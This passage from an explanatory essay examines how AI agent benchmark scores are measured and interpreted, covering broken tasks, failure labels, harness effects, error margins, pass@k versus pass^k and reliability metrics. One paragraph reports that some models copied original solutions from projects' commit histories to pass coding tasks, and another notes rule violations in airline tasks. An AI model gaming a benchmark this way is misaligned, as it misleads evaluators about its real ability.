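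A pass rate of 80.3% is about 587 passes. The minimum number on broken tasks depends on which review is right:

| Review | Broken tasks | Sound tasks | Fewest passes on broken tasks | Possible pass rate on sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents and a researcher | 200 | 531 | 56 (7.7 points) | 73–100% |
| Engineers | 249 | 482 | 105 (14.4 points) | 70–100% |

This happens because some broken tasks can still be passed. Low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass, but they can't explain all of these passes. By the engineers' figures, an agent that passed every sound task and every task whose main fault was low coverage would score 75.3%. The other five points must come from tasks with a different main fault, though some of those may also have had low-coverage tests, since the engineers often gave a task several labels.

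An agent can also pass an overly strict test by guessing the detail it requires, perhaps from conventions in the surrounding code. This takes skill, though not quite the skill the benchmark was meant to test. Another way to pass is to find the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

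The last column of the table shows how little we can learn from the remaining failures. The best model failed about 144 tasks, fewer than either count of broken tasks. It could therefore have solved every sound task, if all its failures were on broken ones, or failed more than a quarter of the sound tasks, if none were.

Broken tasks matter more as agents improve, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. Suppose 12 of the 240 tasks in APEX-Agents 1.1 were impossible to pass. They would cause about 7% of the failures of an agent that scored 24.0%, but 32% of the failures of one that scored 84.2%.

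This happened on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes how the benchmark's developers checked the failures of an agent that had scored 78%. The grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, some because of tiny rounding differences. The developers removed a ninth task because its data was no longer online. The score rose to 95%, leaving two failed tasks. These faults had been much less apparent when the best agents scored about 20%.

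### How APEX-Agents failures divide

Vidgen and colleagues divided the January runs by score. For Gemini 3 Flash, the best agent at the time, 24.0% of runs passed, 40.3% met none of the criteria, 32.6% met some, and 3.2% exceeded the 250-step limit.

Part of the 40.3% comes from the 92 single-criterion tasks, where partial credit is impossible, so the figure may overstate how often the agent achieved nothing. These tasks account for 19% of all runs. If Gemini 3 Flash passed and timed out on them at its average rates, they contributed about 14 of the 40.3 points, and on the other tasks, slightly more than half of the failed runs that finished met at least one criterion.

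An agent can also score zero after coming close to the answer. It may have opened the right model, updated twenty cells correctly and made a mistake in the last one. Dividing results by score therefore can't separate missing knowledge from poor planning or an arithmetic mistake.

Gemini 3 Flash would have scored only 27.2% even if every run that hit the step limit had passed. The limit could matter more for Kimi K2 Thinking, which exceeded it in 29.8% of runs. But agents that ran this long were typically repeating themselves, so few of those runs would probably have passed with more steps.

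The record of a run can support a more specific explanation of a failure. On version 1.1, Bennett and colleagues found that Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the project's communications in 93.1% of runs, while Kimi K3 rarely did. If Kimi K3 fails a task because it used a mean where an email asks for a median, it most likely never read the email. Putting the email in the prompt and running the task again would test this directly.

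### Is missing knowledge the bottleneck?

Sun and colleagues tried to identify causes in ALE. They classified the failures of one agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code harness, on the public tasks:

| Group | Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Approach | Incomplete or abandoned | 17% |
| Understanding | Gap in domain knowledge | 25% |
| Understanding | Invented facts or results | 6% |
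| Execution | Wrong output format | 10% |
| Execution | Bug in the implementation | 8% |
| Execution | Trouble with a graphical interface | 4% |

Approach and understanding together make up 78%. Sun and colleagues conclude from this that the main bottleneck is "domain knowledge rather than execution capability".

Their definitions don't support that conclusion. They define an approach failure as one in which the agent understood the domain but chose the wrong plan, and "wrong strategy" explicitly excludes mistakes caused by not knowing the domain. Only the 25% in the knowledge category directly supports the claim. That figure may also be too high, because the instructions for classifying failures are to consider whether a domain expert would have avoided the mistake, and an expert would avoid most mistakes, including careless ones.

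The labeling method adds further doubt. For each failure, OpenAI's Codex read the logs and wrote a summary naming the most important problem. GPT-4o then chose a category from the summary alone. Sun and colleagues report no comparison with human labels. They also excluded timeouts from the breakdown, reasoning that these reflect the environment and not the agent's reasoning.

One example shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. The agent had to review nine chest X-rays and decide which of two doctors had marked a collapsed area of lung more accurately. It examined a few images in detail, then relied on coordinates and rules of thumb for later ones, and scored 0.333. This could count as a knowledge gap, because a radiologist would have done better, but it could also count as a wrong strategy or as abandoned work. Better instructions might help if the agent could read the images but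 stopped examining them closely, but they wouldn't help if it couldn't read them.

The classification suggests that fixing bugs and file formats alone would not have made most of these runs pass, but it doesn't establish what would have.

### Whether people agree on the cause

Labels are more useful when different people would assign the same ones. MAST, a taxonomy from the University of California, Berkeley, lists 14 kinds of failure in systems where several agents work together, including ignoring the task's instructions, stopping too early and wrongly approving faulty output. Its developers refined the definitions over several rounds. Three experts then labelled 15 runs independently, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.88. This suggests that people can learn to apply such a list consistently, although 15 runs is a small sample.

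Agreement was lower in some later work. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people labelled 536 failed runs and reached a kappa of 0.57 on the exact set of mistake categories. On the least reliable category, repeated or stalled progress, it was 0.37. All three chose the same point of failure in 73.9% of cases but the same categories in 52.2%. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of 0.40 on whether agents had grounded what they told one another.

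Models also disagree about which step caused a failure. In a dataset that *ReCast* (2026) describes, three models all chose the same step for 766 of 1,496 failures, and people had to decide 384. If careful labellers differ this much, the gap in ALE between wrong strategies (30%) and missing knowledge (25%) is too small to mean much.

Even a label that everyone agrees on may not identify the cause of a failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to successful runs as well as failed ones. It found incorrect verification in 94% of GPT-OSS-120B's failed runs, but also in 50% of its successful ones. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures were 66% and 14%, so the label is a much better clue to what went wrong in that model's runs. An analysis of only failed runs would not show this difference.

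### The same model in a different harness

Changing the harness but not the model is a more direct way to test whether the model failed because it lacked knowledge. If the model fails with one set of tools and passes with another, a fixed lack of knowledge did not cause the failure.

Sun and colleagues compared how much the model and the harness affect pass rates on ALE. Pass rates with the OpenClaw harness ranged from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. The spread was 4.9 points across five harnesses running GPT-5.5 and 7.2 points across three running Claude Opus 4.7. They conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness.

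This ratio depends heavily on which models and harnesses are compared. A range tends to grow with the number of options, and the comparison included a dozen models, some of them weak, but only three to five harnesses, all competitive. Someone choosing between two leading models would get a different impression. GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 6.0 points in OpenClaw but by only 0.3 in Cursor, another harness. The paper's results for GPT-5.4, which the comparison leaves out, range from 7.2% in Codex to 20.5% in OpenClaw, a 13.3-point gap that is nearly as large as the spread between models.

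In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) varied only the agent's tools. One version had specific tools, such as one for reading spreadsheets, while another had only a command line (bash), where it could write and run its own programs. They tested both on APEX-Agents and on TheAgentCompany, a benchmark set in a simulated software company.

| Benchmark | Model | Pass rate with specific tools | Pass rate with a command line |
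|---|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.2% | 30.0% |
| APEX-Agents | GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 28.3% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.1% | 50.6% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.5 | 25.3% | 47.7% |

With specific tools, Claude Opus 4.8 had almost the same pass rate on both benchmarks, but its failures had different causes. The command line removed about a third of the failures on TheAgentCompany and only about 8% on APEX-Agents. Mak and colleagues suggest that flexible tools help more with coding and moving between applications than with professional reasoning. The model-assigned failure labels fit this explanation. On APEX-Agents, the failures were mostly omitted requirements, misapplied professional rules, and wrong numbers or formats, whichever tools the agent had. But Mak and colleagues had to build the list of tools for TheAgentCompany themselves, and a better list might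 have narrowed the gap.

Claude Opus 4.8 can also score higher than 30.0%. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* gives it 42.5% on APEX-Agents before the revision. Mak and colleagues used the default reasoning effort, whereas the leaderboard uses the maximum, and the set-ups also differed in other ways. So at least 12 points' worth of failures in their study probably came from the settings rather than a limit of the model.

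No single harness produces the best score for every model. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the benchmark developers' harness and 78% in Claude Code, before any grading fixes. The older Claude Opus 4.1 scored almost 10 points higher in the developers' harness than in Claude Code. Using the same harness for every model can therefore make one model's failures look like a lack of ability when they are partly due to a poor match between the model and the harness.

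### From "fails now" to "cannot"

A claim that an agent "cannot" do a task may be about a particular model in one harness, the same model in any harness, the model after more training, or AI systems in general. A failed run is weak evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the last. Each agent attempted each APEX-Agents task eight times, and even in January, 937 of the 3,840 agent-task pairs included both a pass and a failure.

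The rise in APEX-Agents scores suggests that a task isn't necessarily beyond AI just because the best agent fails it repeatedly. In January, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once in eight runs, more than any other agent. Mercor later reported a pass rate of 49.6% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, still on the original version. To average 49.6%, an agent must pass at least that share of the tasks at least once, so Gemini 3.5 Flash must have passed at least 46 tasks that GPT-5.2 had failed in all eight runs. Hedged answers may account for some of these passes, because the score predates the stricter judge.

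The scores on the revised version support the same conclusion. Claude Fable 5.1 failed 31.4% of runs in September, and Gemini 4 Carbon failed 15.8% in late November. The failure rate fell by about half in under three months, almost certainly on unchanged tasks. Unless the new passes are false, at least that share of the September failures came from neither impossible tasks nor a lasting limit of AI.

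These gains came from newer models, so they don't show that the January models could have done the tasks all along. More training can also change what a given model does. GPT-OSS-120B passed 4.7% of the time in January, and Mercor (2026) reported in June that a training method from Trajectory Labs had raised the model's pass rate on APEX-Agents from 5% to 25%. If the training used the same tasks as the test, part of that gain came from practicing them.

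A narrow claim of inability can still be well supported. Suppose an expert completes a task with the same files and tools, while a model fails it in dozens of runs, in several harnesses, with no step limit and with hints about where to look. That would be good evidence that the model can't do the task without further training, but little evidence about a model released three months later. Waiting for a better model won't help with a task like the one from flipt, because an agent that follows the requirements will fail until someone corrects the test.

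## How precise a reported rate is

A pass rate comes from a limited number of tasks and runs, so it would be an estimate even if every task were sound and every verdict correct. Vidgen and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval of 20.7% to 27.3% for Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate of 24.0%. If someone repeated the whole exercise 100 times, about 95 of the resulting intervals should contain the true rate. How wide the interval needs to be depends on which true rate is meant.

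### These tasks or tasks like them

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the agency's 2026 publication on benchmark statistics, distinguishes two rates that people often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's tasks. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the wider set of similar tasks.

Benchmark accuracy is uncertain only because results vary between runs. Generalized accuracy is also uncertain because the experts could have written 480 other tasks, which might have been easier or harder. Tasks in APEX-Agents also share projects, so the choice of a single project can affect the difficulty of up to 20 tasks. For example, if one project has unusually messy files, all of its tasks may be hard.

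Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of two models whose answers never change between runs. On 100 true-or-false questions, one gets 50 right and the other 52. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but another 100 could easily reverse the order, because a score near 50% typically moves by about five questions from one set to the next.

Most leaderboard readers need the generalized rate. For example, a bank needs it to know how an agent would handle the bank's own files.

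### The margin on 24.0%

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out the standard formulas. If an agent runs once on each of n independent tasks and passes a share p of them, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a pass rate of 24.0% on 480 tasks, the standard error is √(0.24 × 0.76 / 480), or 1.95 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 3.8 points, in each direction, so it runs from 20.2% to 27.8%.

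The reported interval is narrower, with a margin of 3.3 points, because each agent ran eight times on every task. Miller splits the variance of a score (the square of its standard error) into two parts:

variance = (V_tasks + V_runs / K) / n

V_tasks measures how much the agent's chance of passing differs between tasks, V_runs measures how much its results differ between runs of the same task, and K is the number of runs per task. Extra runs shrink only the second part. Working backwards from the reported interval, V_tasks is about 0.13 and V_runs about 0.05 for Gemini 3 Flash, which gives these margins:

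| Runs per task | Margin for similar tasks | Margin for these 480 tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 8 | 3.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 100 | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |

After eight runs of each task, further runs would make the score on these 480 tasks more exact but would barely improve it as an estimate of performance on other tasks. Adding new tasks would improve that estimate much more. By the same formula, one run on each of 960 tasks would give a margin of 2.7 points, with a quarter of the runs that Vidgen and colleagues used for each agent. However, running an agent again is much easier than having experts write another 480 tasks.

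Vidgen and colleagues calculated their interval with the bootstrap, a resampling method. They first averaged the eight runs of each task. They then drew 480 tasks at random from the 480, putting each one back after drawing it, so some tasks appeared several times and about 37% did not appear. They averaged the pass rates of the drawn tasks, and repeated the drawing and averaging 10,000 times. The spread of the 10,000 averages gave the interval.

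Resampling tasks rather than single runs is important because eight runs of the Kenvue question provide little more information about other questions than one run does. Treating all 3,840 runs as independent would give a margin of only 1.4 points, which is far too narrow for a claim about similar tasks.

### Tasks that share a project

The bootstrap still treats the 480 tasks as independent of one another, although they come from only 33 projects. If an agent that does well on one task in a project tends to do well on the others too, the tasks contain less information than 480 unrelated ones would. For groups of equal size, the variance grows by a factor of

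1 + (m − 1) × r,

where m is the number of tasks per group and r is the correlation between results in the same group. APEX-Agents has 14.5 tasks per project on average. With an assumed correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1 + 13.5 × 0.1 = 2.35. The margin grows by the square root of that, from 3.3 to 5.1 points, so the interval becomes 18.9% to 29.1%. The 480 tasks are then worth about 204 independent ones.

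Nobody has published the actual correlation for APEX-Agents, but 0.1 isn't extreme. Miller calculated standard errors with and without this correction for three older benchmarks. The correction multiplied them by 3.05 on DROP, which has many questions about each passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which translates each math problem into several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, which has only a few questions per passage. If the groups were equal in size, those factors would correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Tasks in the same APEX-Agents project share files but have different requirements, so their correlation is probably lower than DROP's.

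Someone with per-task results could avoid the assumption by resampling whole projects instead of tasks. The correction matters only for conclusions about new projects, but those are usually the conclusions readers care about.

### How much one run can move the score

Many published scores come from a single run per task. To measure how much these scores vary, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, tested three open models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They ran each model in two harnesses and at two settings of temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They repeated each of the twelve combinations ten times on every task, making 60,000 runs in total.

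The gap between the lowest and highest of each combination's ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across the twelve combinations. A reported gain of two or three points from one run per task may therefore be luck. The 6.0-point gap overstates the usual error because it compares the extremes of ten scores in the most variable combination. The standard deviations, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, are a better guide. They agree with the estimate for Gemini 3 Flash above, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.0 point for a single pass through APEX-Agents.

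The formula for one run per task already includes this variation, so it doesn't need to be added to the ordinary margin of error. One of the agents solved 34.4% of the tasks on average, and the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points for that score. The variation between runs, about 1.5 points, is one component of that error.

Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model deterministic, did not remove the variation. Small differences in how computers do the arithmetic can still change a word, and the agent then continues from the changed text. In one pair of such runs, the model's reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or pieces of words), then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. In the first run, the agent searched a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory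 and solved the task.

A lower temperature can also change the ability being measured. One model's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% in the same harness when the temperature went from 1.0 to zero. Miller advises against adjusting the temperature to reduce noise, partly for this reason.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, it takes about nine runs per agent to detect a two-point improvement and 36 to detect a one-point improvement. A developer can use these run counts to check whether a change helped on these 500 tasks. They are too low for a claim about software tasks in general, because the calculation doesn't include the variation that comes from which tasks were chosen.

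That choice accounted for most of the variation in a smaller study of more recent agents. When Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, 78% of the variance in its scores came from differences between tasks and 22% from differences between runs. For Gemini 3 Flash on APEX-Agents, the estimates above give about 70% and 30%. A separate metric, pass^k, measures how often an agent passes the same task in all of k runs.

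### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

A leaderboard comparison can be more precise than the separate margins suggest, because every agent faces the same tasks. If the benchmark happens to contain many hard tasks, all the scores fall, and the gap between two agents changes much less. The standard error of the gap is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B),

where SE_A and SE_B are the agents' own standard errors and r is now the correlation between their results on the same tasks. The more the agents agree on which tasks are hard, the smaller the error.

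Vidgen and colleagues used McNemar's exact test, which ignores every task on which two agents have the same result. Suppose agent A passes 115 of 480 tasks, agent B passes 110, and 75 of the tasks they pass are the same. That leaves 40 tasks that only A passed and 35 that only B passed. If the agents were equally good, each task that only one agent passed would be equally likely to be A's or B's. A split at least as uneven as 40 to 35 would then happen by chance about 64% of the time, so it's little evidence that A is better. The split would have to reach 47 to 28, a difference of about four percentage points in pass rate, for that probability to fall below 5%.

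In January's results, Gemini 3 Flash scored 24.0% and GPT-5.2 scored 23.0%. A test comparing the two gave a probability of 55.5%, so the difference was not statistically significant and does not establish which model was better.

Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for a paired test. GPT-5.2's interval was 19.8% to 26.2% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 15.5% to 21.3%. These overlap, but by the paired test, two equally good agents would show a difference at least this large only 0.7% of the time. The test treats tasks as independent. If the differences between the two agents were correlated at 0.1 within projects, the 0.7% would rise to about 8%, which is not significant by the usual standard.

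Testing many pairs of agents raises the chance of a false finding. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, one or two pairs would still be expected to show a significant difference at the 5% level by chance. Vidgen and colleagues therefore applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the significant ones. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) likewise concludes that ranking several models requires both the pairing and such a correction.

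Extra runs help more when comparing two agents than when measuring one. If the agents are similar, the effect of task difficulty largely cancels out, so random variation between runs makes up more of the remaining error. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For models that solve about half of them, the smallest significant gap is 11 points without pairing and 8 points with it. Pairing and averaging over many runs together reduce it to between 2 and 4 points.

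### The leaders in November 2026

Mercor gives margins for the top five agents on APEX-Agents: 84.2% ± 4.3 for Gemini 4 Carbon, 82.4% ± 4.3 for Gemini 4 Argon, 80.1% ± 4.7 for Claude Fable 5.2, 78.0% ± 4.8 for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 77.6% ± 4.5 for Hy4. These margins are wider than January's mainly because the benchmark now has half as many tasks. Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology* also lists three runs per task instead of eight.

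All five intervals overlap, but that doesn't make the five agents equal. The table compares each gap with its 95% margin, first for agents whose results are unrelated and then for an assumed correlation of 0.5:

| Compared with Gemini 4 Carbon | Gap | Margin, no correlation | Margin, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.8 points | 6.1 points | 4.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 points | 6.4 points | 4.5 points |
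| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 6.2 points | 6.4 points | 4.6 points |
| Hy4 | 6.6 points | 6.2 points | 4.4 points |

Gemini 4 Carbon is probably better than Hy4 and Gemini 4 Hydrogen on tasks like these. Its lead over Argon could easily be luck, and would be significant only if the correlation were above 0.9. Whether its lead over Claude Fable 5.2 is significant is borderline and depends on the real correlation.

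Even the two larger leads are not secure. Version 1.1 has about 7.7 tasks per project, so a correlation of 0.1 between results within a project would widen every margin by about 30%. With a correlation of 0.5 between agents, both leads would still exceed their margins, but they would not after a strict correction for comparing all ten pairs of the five agents. The top score in a close list also probably reflects some luck, so on new, similar tasks Gemini 4 Carbon would be more likely to score slightly below 84.2% than above it.

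None of these margins includes the judge's errors or the effect of the prompt's wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) points out that adding tasks does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from choices such as the judge and the prompt wording.

### A score of zero

The ordinary formula fails when an agent passes no tasks. With p = 0, the standard error is also zero, as if the result were certain. Sun and colleagues report a score of 0.0% on 38 tasks for most agents on the hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam.

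A better approach is to find the highest true rate that would still leave a 5% chance of 38 failures in a row. An agent with a true rate of p fails all 38 independent tasks with probability (1 − p)³⁸, which equals 5% when p is about 7.6%. This is the one-sided 95% upper bound. Dividing three by the number of tasks approximates it, giving 7.9% here. The bound would fall to 1% only if an agent failed about 300 tasks without a single pass.

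For the few agents that passed one of the 38 tasks, the 95% interval for the pass rate runs from about 0.1% to 14%. One pass is therefore weak evidence that these agents are better than those that passed none.

Repeating the runs would narrow the bound only for the same 38 tasks. If an agent failed each of them five times, its average pass rate on those tasks would be at most about 1.6%, with the same 95% confidence. It might still reliably solve 7.6% of similar tasks, if the 38 happened to include none of the ones it can solve. The 7.6% bound itself applies only to tasks as hard as those in this tier, not to professional computer work in general.

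## From one run to reliable performance

Even an exact pass rate doesn't show whether an agent always passes the same tasks or has a similar chance of passing each one. Running each task several times helps to distinguish these cases. Two measures summarize the results. Pass@k is the share of tasks that the agent passes at least once in k runs, and pass^k is the share that it passes in all k runs.

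### Counting repeated runs

Both measures are averages of estimates for single tasks, and they are equal when k is 1. Suppose an agent has run n times on a task and passed c times. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. In C(n − c, k) of these choices every run is a failure, and in C(c, k) of them every run is a pass. The estimates for that task are therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

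pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

If an agent passes three of eight runs, there are 28 possible pairs of runs. Ten pairs contain two failures, so pass@2 is 18/28, or 64%. Three pairs contain two passes, so pass^2 is 3/28, or 11%. Squaring the observed rate of 3/8 would give 14% for pass^2, which is too high on average because it also counts each passing run as a pair with itself.

Chen and colleagues at OpenAI published this estimator for pass@k in the 2021 paper that introduced the programming model Codex. They generated many programs for each problem and checked whether any passed the unit tests. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench, because a customer service agent may get the same request from thousands of people and must handle it properly every time. pass@k measures whether an agent can solve a task in several attempts, while pass^k measures how reliably it does so.

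### What the 24.0% consisted of

If Gemini 3 Flash had had a 24% chance on every APEX-Agents task in January, it would have passed 89% of the tasks at least once in eight runs (1 − 0.76⁸). It would have passed almost none of them in all eight (0.24⁸, or about 0.001%). Vidgen and colleagues report a pass@8 of 36.7% and a pass^8 of 13.4%, which gives a very different picture:

| Agent | pass@1 | Tasks never passed | Tasks sometimes passed | Tasks always passed |
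|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.0% | 63.3% | 23.3% | 13.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.0% | 60.0% | 29.0% | 11.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18.4% | 66.0% | 25.2% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.4% | 62.7% | 30.8% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3 Flash failed about 304 of the 480 tasks on every run, passed about 64 on every run, and had mixed results on about 112. The tasks it always passed account for 13.4 of its 24.0 points. The other 10.6 come from the tasks with mixed results, on which it passed about 45% of runs on average. "24% reliable" is therefore a poor description of most of the tasks, which the model either always passed or always failed.

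The split depends on the number of runs. An agent with a 5% chance of passing a task will fail it eight times in a row about 66% of the time, so some of the tasks it never passed are ones it could pass with more runs. Likewise, it would occasionally fail some of the tasks it always passed. The eighth run raised no agent's pass@k by more than a point, so further runs would have moved tasks out of the "never" group slowly.

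Grading errors affect the two measures in opposite directions. Eight passes in eight runs require eight correct verdicts. By the earlier estimate, the January judge failed about 7% of fully correct outputs with four criteria. If those errors were independent, even a flawless agent would pass all eight runs on only 56% of such tasks. The real effect is probably smaller, because an agent's answers to one task tend to be similar and the judge would often treat them alike. A single false pass in eight runs can make pass@k too high. So can a lucky guess, since an agent that chooses at random between a mean and a median will almost certainly be right at least once in eight runs.

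### Why the leader may not be the most consistent

Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro had the same pass@1 in January, but Gemini 3 Pro passed more tasks at least once and Claude Opus 4.5 passed more tasks every time. GPT-5 was 0.1 points behind Gemini 3 Pro on pass@1 but 1.2 points ahead on pass^8. This does not quite fit the claim by Vidgen and colleagues that the ranking of agents stays the same as k increases, from which they conclude that agents differ little in consistency. But GPT-5's lead on pass^8 is only about six tasks, so it may be due to chance.

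The reversal can be larger. Suppose agent A passes 60% of tasks every time and never passes the rest, while agent B has a 70% chance of passing each task on every run. B leads on pass@1 by 70% to 60%, but A leads on pass^4 by 60% to 24%.

Bennett and colleagues reported a similar result for version 1.1 in September. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass@1, 68.6%, but GPT-6 Astra had the highest pass^4, 56.3%, which means it passed about 135 of the 240 tasks in all four runs. GPT-6 Astra's pass@4 was lower than that of other models with a similar pass@1, so it could solve fewer of the tasks but solved them more consistently.

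Claude Fable 5.1's pass^4 cannot have been above 56.3%, so at least 12.3 of its 68.6 points came from tasks it did not always pass. If both figures come from the same four runs, it passed some runs and failed others on at least 16% of the tasks, because each such task can contribute at most three passes out of four.

Bennett and colleagues attribute the variation between runs partly to whether an agent looks for clarifying information. In one run a model would search the project's messages and find the convention it needed, and in another it would not look at all. Suppose an agent finds the right convention in half its runs and guesses between two options in the other half. It will pass 75% of the time. Its pass@4 will be nearly 100%, but its pass^4 will be only 32%. Always searching would close that gap, even if the agent knew no more about finance. Agents also differ in how well they use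 what they find. Claude models searched slightly less often than Gemini models but were generally better at using the information to pass.

The gap between pass@4 and pass^4 was wider on version 1.1 than on the first version. But Mercor had moved important details into the project files, so success depended more on whether the agent looked there, and the wider gap doesn't show that agents had become less consistent. Comparing the 56.3% with January's 13.4% doesn't measure progress either, because the tasks were different and passing four runs in a row is easier than passing eight.

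### When several attempts help

A high pass@k is useful only if a person or program can tell which run succeeded. Someone who ran Gemini 3 Flash eight times on every task would have completed 36.7% of the tasks if they could always spot a correct answer. If they picked one of the eight answers at random, they would have completed 24.0%, the same as with a single run, at eight times the running cost.

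Software is a favorable case for repeated runs because tests can sometimes identify the best one. In Mehta's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, taking the best of three runs raised the share of bugs fixed from 65% to 74% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 44% to 58% for GPT-5. These gains are upper limits, because the benchmark's hidden tests were used to identify the best run. A developer with a newly reported bug usually has no such test and may have to read all three fixes.

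The gains are also smaller than the average pass rates would suggest. If GPT-5 had a 44% chance of fixing each bug on every attempt, it would have fixed about 83% of the bugs in three attempts. It fixed only 62% in five attempts, because it kept failing on the same bugs.

When no test is available, taking the most common answer across several runs can help if the mistakes vary. If an agent gives the correct ratio, 32.38, in three of eight runs at the Kenvue task and five different wrong answers in the others, the most common answer is correct. But if the agent uses the adjusted earnings figure in five runs, the most common answer is 15.3, which is wrong.

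pass^k matters most when the same request keeps coming back. A customer who receives a refusal will reasonably object if the same agent granted an identical refund yesterday. For a job that a firm does only once, pass@1 is the more relevant average, but the repeated runs still help the firm learn which kinds of job to hand over.

### Four dimensions of reliability

Engineers usually mean more by reliability than getting the same result each time. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes it as performing an intended function dependably over a stated period and under stated conditions. By that standard, an agent that finds its evidence incomplete and passes the case to a person has behaved reliably, though most benchmarks would count the run as a failure.

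A team at Princeton University proposed a set of measurements in February 2026. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into four dimensions:

| Dimension | What it covers | How the team measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs | Five runs of each task |
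| Robustness | Whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change | Accuracy with reworded prompts, tool faults or new data formats, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results | A confidence rating from 0 to 100 after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the consequences are | A language model's reading of the full record |

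For each task, the score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that passed. It is 1 if all five runs pass or all fail, 0.36 if four pass, and 0.04 if three pass. An error in the original formula gave every task with mixed results a zero, and the team corrected it in the final version.

The predictability score is 1 minus the average squared difference between the agent's confidence (as a fraction) and the result, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. An agent that always states 50% confidence gets 0.75, so scores near that are unimpressive. The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness.

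Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of this average because many harmless runs could hide a rare disaster. The safety score can still look reassuring. According to Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, GPT-5.5 scored 0.96 even though it broke a rule in 6.4% of cases. The violations had an average severity of 0.6 on a scale up to 1, so the score was 1 − 0.064 × 0.6 ≈ 0.96. An airline might well find violations in about one in 16 cases unacceptable. Across the models, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

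### Whether reliability kept up with accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. They used only the 26 τ-bench airline tasks without known errors. They conclude that reliability improved only slightly over that period, while accuracy rose steadily.

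Results for two of OpenAI's models illustrate the pattern. The figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and from Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5:

| Measure | GPT-5.2 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on τ-bench | GPT-5.5 on GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
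| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |

On τ-bench, accuracy rose by 19 points and overall reliability by 0.08. Nearly two thirds of the gain in reliability came from better predictability, and consistency barely changed. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GPT-5.5 was also much less consistent on GAIA than on τ-bench, perhaps because an agent can go wrong in more ways when searching the open web than when using a fixed set of airline tools.

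Larger models weren't always more consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task, so their runs vary more. Agents generally chose similar kinds of action from run to run but took them in a different order.

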